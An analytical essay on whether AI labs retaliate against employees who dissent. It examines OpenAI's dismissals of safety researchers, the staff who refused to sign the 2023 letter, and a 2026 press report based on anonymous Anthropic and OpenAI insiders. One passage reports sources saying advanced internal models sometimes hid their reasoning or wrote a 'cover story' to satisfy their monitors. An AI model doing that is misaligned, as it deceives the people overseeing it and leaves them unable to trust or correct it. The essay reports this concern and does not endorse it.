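In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo, who reported the story for The Information, could not establish what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He believed OpenAI dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board, which the company has denied.

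Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which action it fired him for, so he could give the public his side of the story. Mowshowitz thinks this made OpenAI look worse and may have affected how it handled the 2026 dismissals. If so, OpenAI learned that it could avoid some criticism by explaining less, but doing so left its staff to guess what the rule is.

Aschenbrenner had also refused to sign the November 2023 letter defending Altman, and he was an ally of Sutskever. His dismissal became public about a month after Altman rejoined the board. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* names Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and Cullen O'Keefe as other safety-minded employees who appear not to have signed. All four had left by mid-May 2024, so at least a sixth of the 23 people who didn't sign left within six months.

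Kokotajlo and Leike resigned because they had lost confidence in the company, and people who already doubted its leaders were more likely both to refuse to sign and to leave. Their departures therefore don't show that OpenAI punished people for refusing. But colleagues who knew who had refused could conclude that refusing was unwise.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive, accusing her of sexual discrimination. She had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, The Wall Street Journal reported that February. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Employees who hear of such a case may fear for their reputations as well as their jobs.

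All these people had objected to something OpenAI was doing, and in each case the company gave another reason for dismissing them. Some such cases would occur even without retaliation, though together they look like a pattern. If a company dismisses 100 employees a year for ordinary reasons, and 5% of its staff are known internal critics, about five critics will lose their jobs each year by chance, and journalists will write only about those five.

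An employee can become cautious without being sure that any one case was retaliation. If she thinks each of the three episodes had a 50% chance of being retaliation, and treats them as independent, she should put the chance that at least one was at about 88%. OpenAI could reduce her suspicion by letting an independent person examine the evidence in confidence and publish a conclusion.

### Unnamed sources at Anthropic and OpenAI

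Some lab employees talk to journalists anonymously. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She had talked to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

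Her sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Balesni and Korbak had been warning about the loss of visibility into models' reasoning before OpenAI dismissed them.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Both companies accepted part of the concern, but IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Mills's article included no response from executives to the charge that they would put profit first.

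The article reached politicians quickly. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year. In early trading that day, Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time, although other news could have caused the fall. Both companies had to respond publicly to a warning that employees could not have published under their own names without risking their careers.

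But readers could not tell how many of the sources worked at each company, and some of the people Mills talked to worked at neither. Two dozen people would be less than 0.2% of the two companies' combined staff of roughly 16,000. The sources were also describing their colleagues' opinions, and "many employees" could mean 50 people or 5,000.

An OpenAI engineer who thought she was alone in her doubts could also see from the article that she probably wasn't, and could assume that others at the company had read it. But as with the anonymous signatures on the Right to Warn letter, she couldn't tell who the other doubters were, and this time she didn't even know how many of them worked at OpenAI. The article's sources may not have known each other's identities either.

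Anonymous leaks can also make open dissent more dangerous. When a leak appears, investigators will suspect the people who have openly raised the same concern. Korbak had been one of the more outspoken employees at OpenAI about how hard Astra was to monitor. If he and his colleagues are telling the truth, someone else gave The Information its story and the three of them came under suspicion for it. Employees who see this may decide that talking to a reporter anonymously is safer than objecting at a meeting.

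Employees who dissent under their own names do not always lose their jobs. Mills quotes a September warning by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's "alignment lead", who evidently still held that job more than two months after he put the risk of human extinction above 10%. However, Anthropic's chief executive had said similar things, and nobody had accused Hubinger of leaking.

After the article appeared, Congressman Greg Casar said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". An employee who testified in public would lose her anonymity, and existing whistleblower laws might not protect her if what she described was dangerous but legal.
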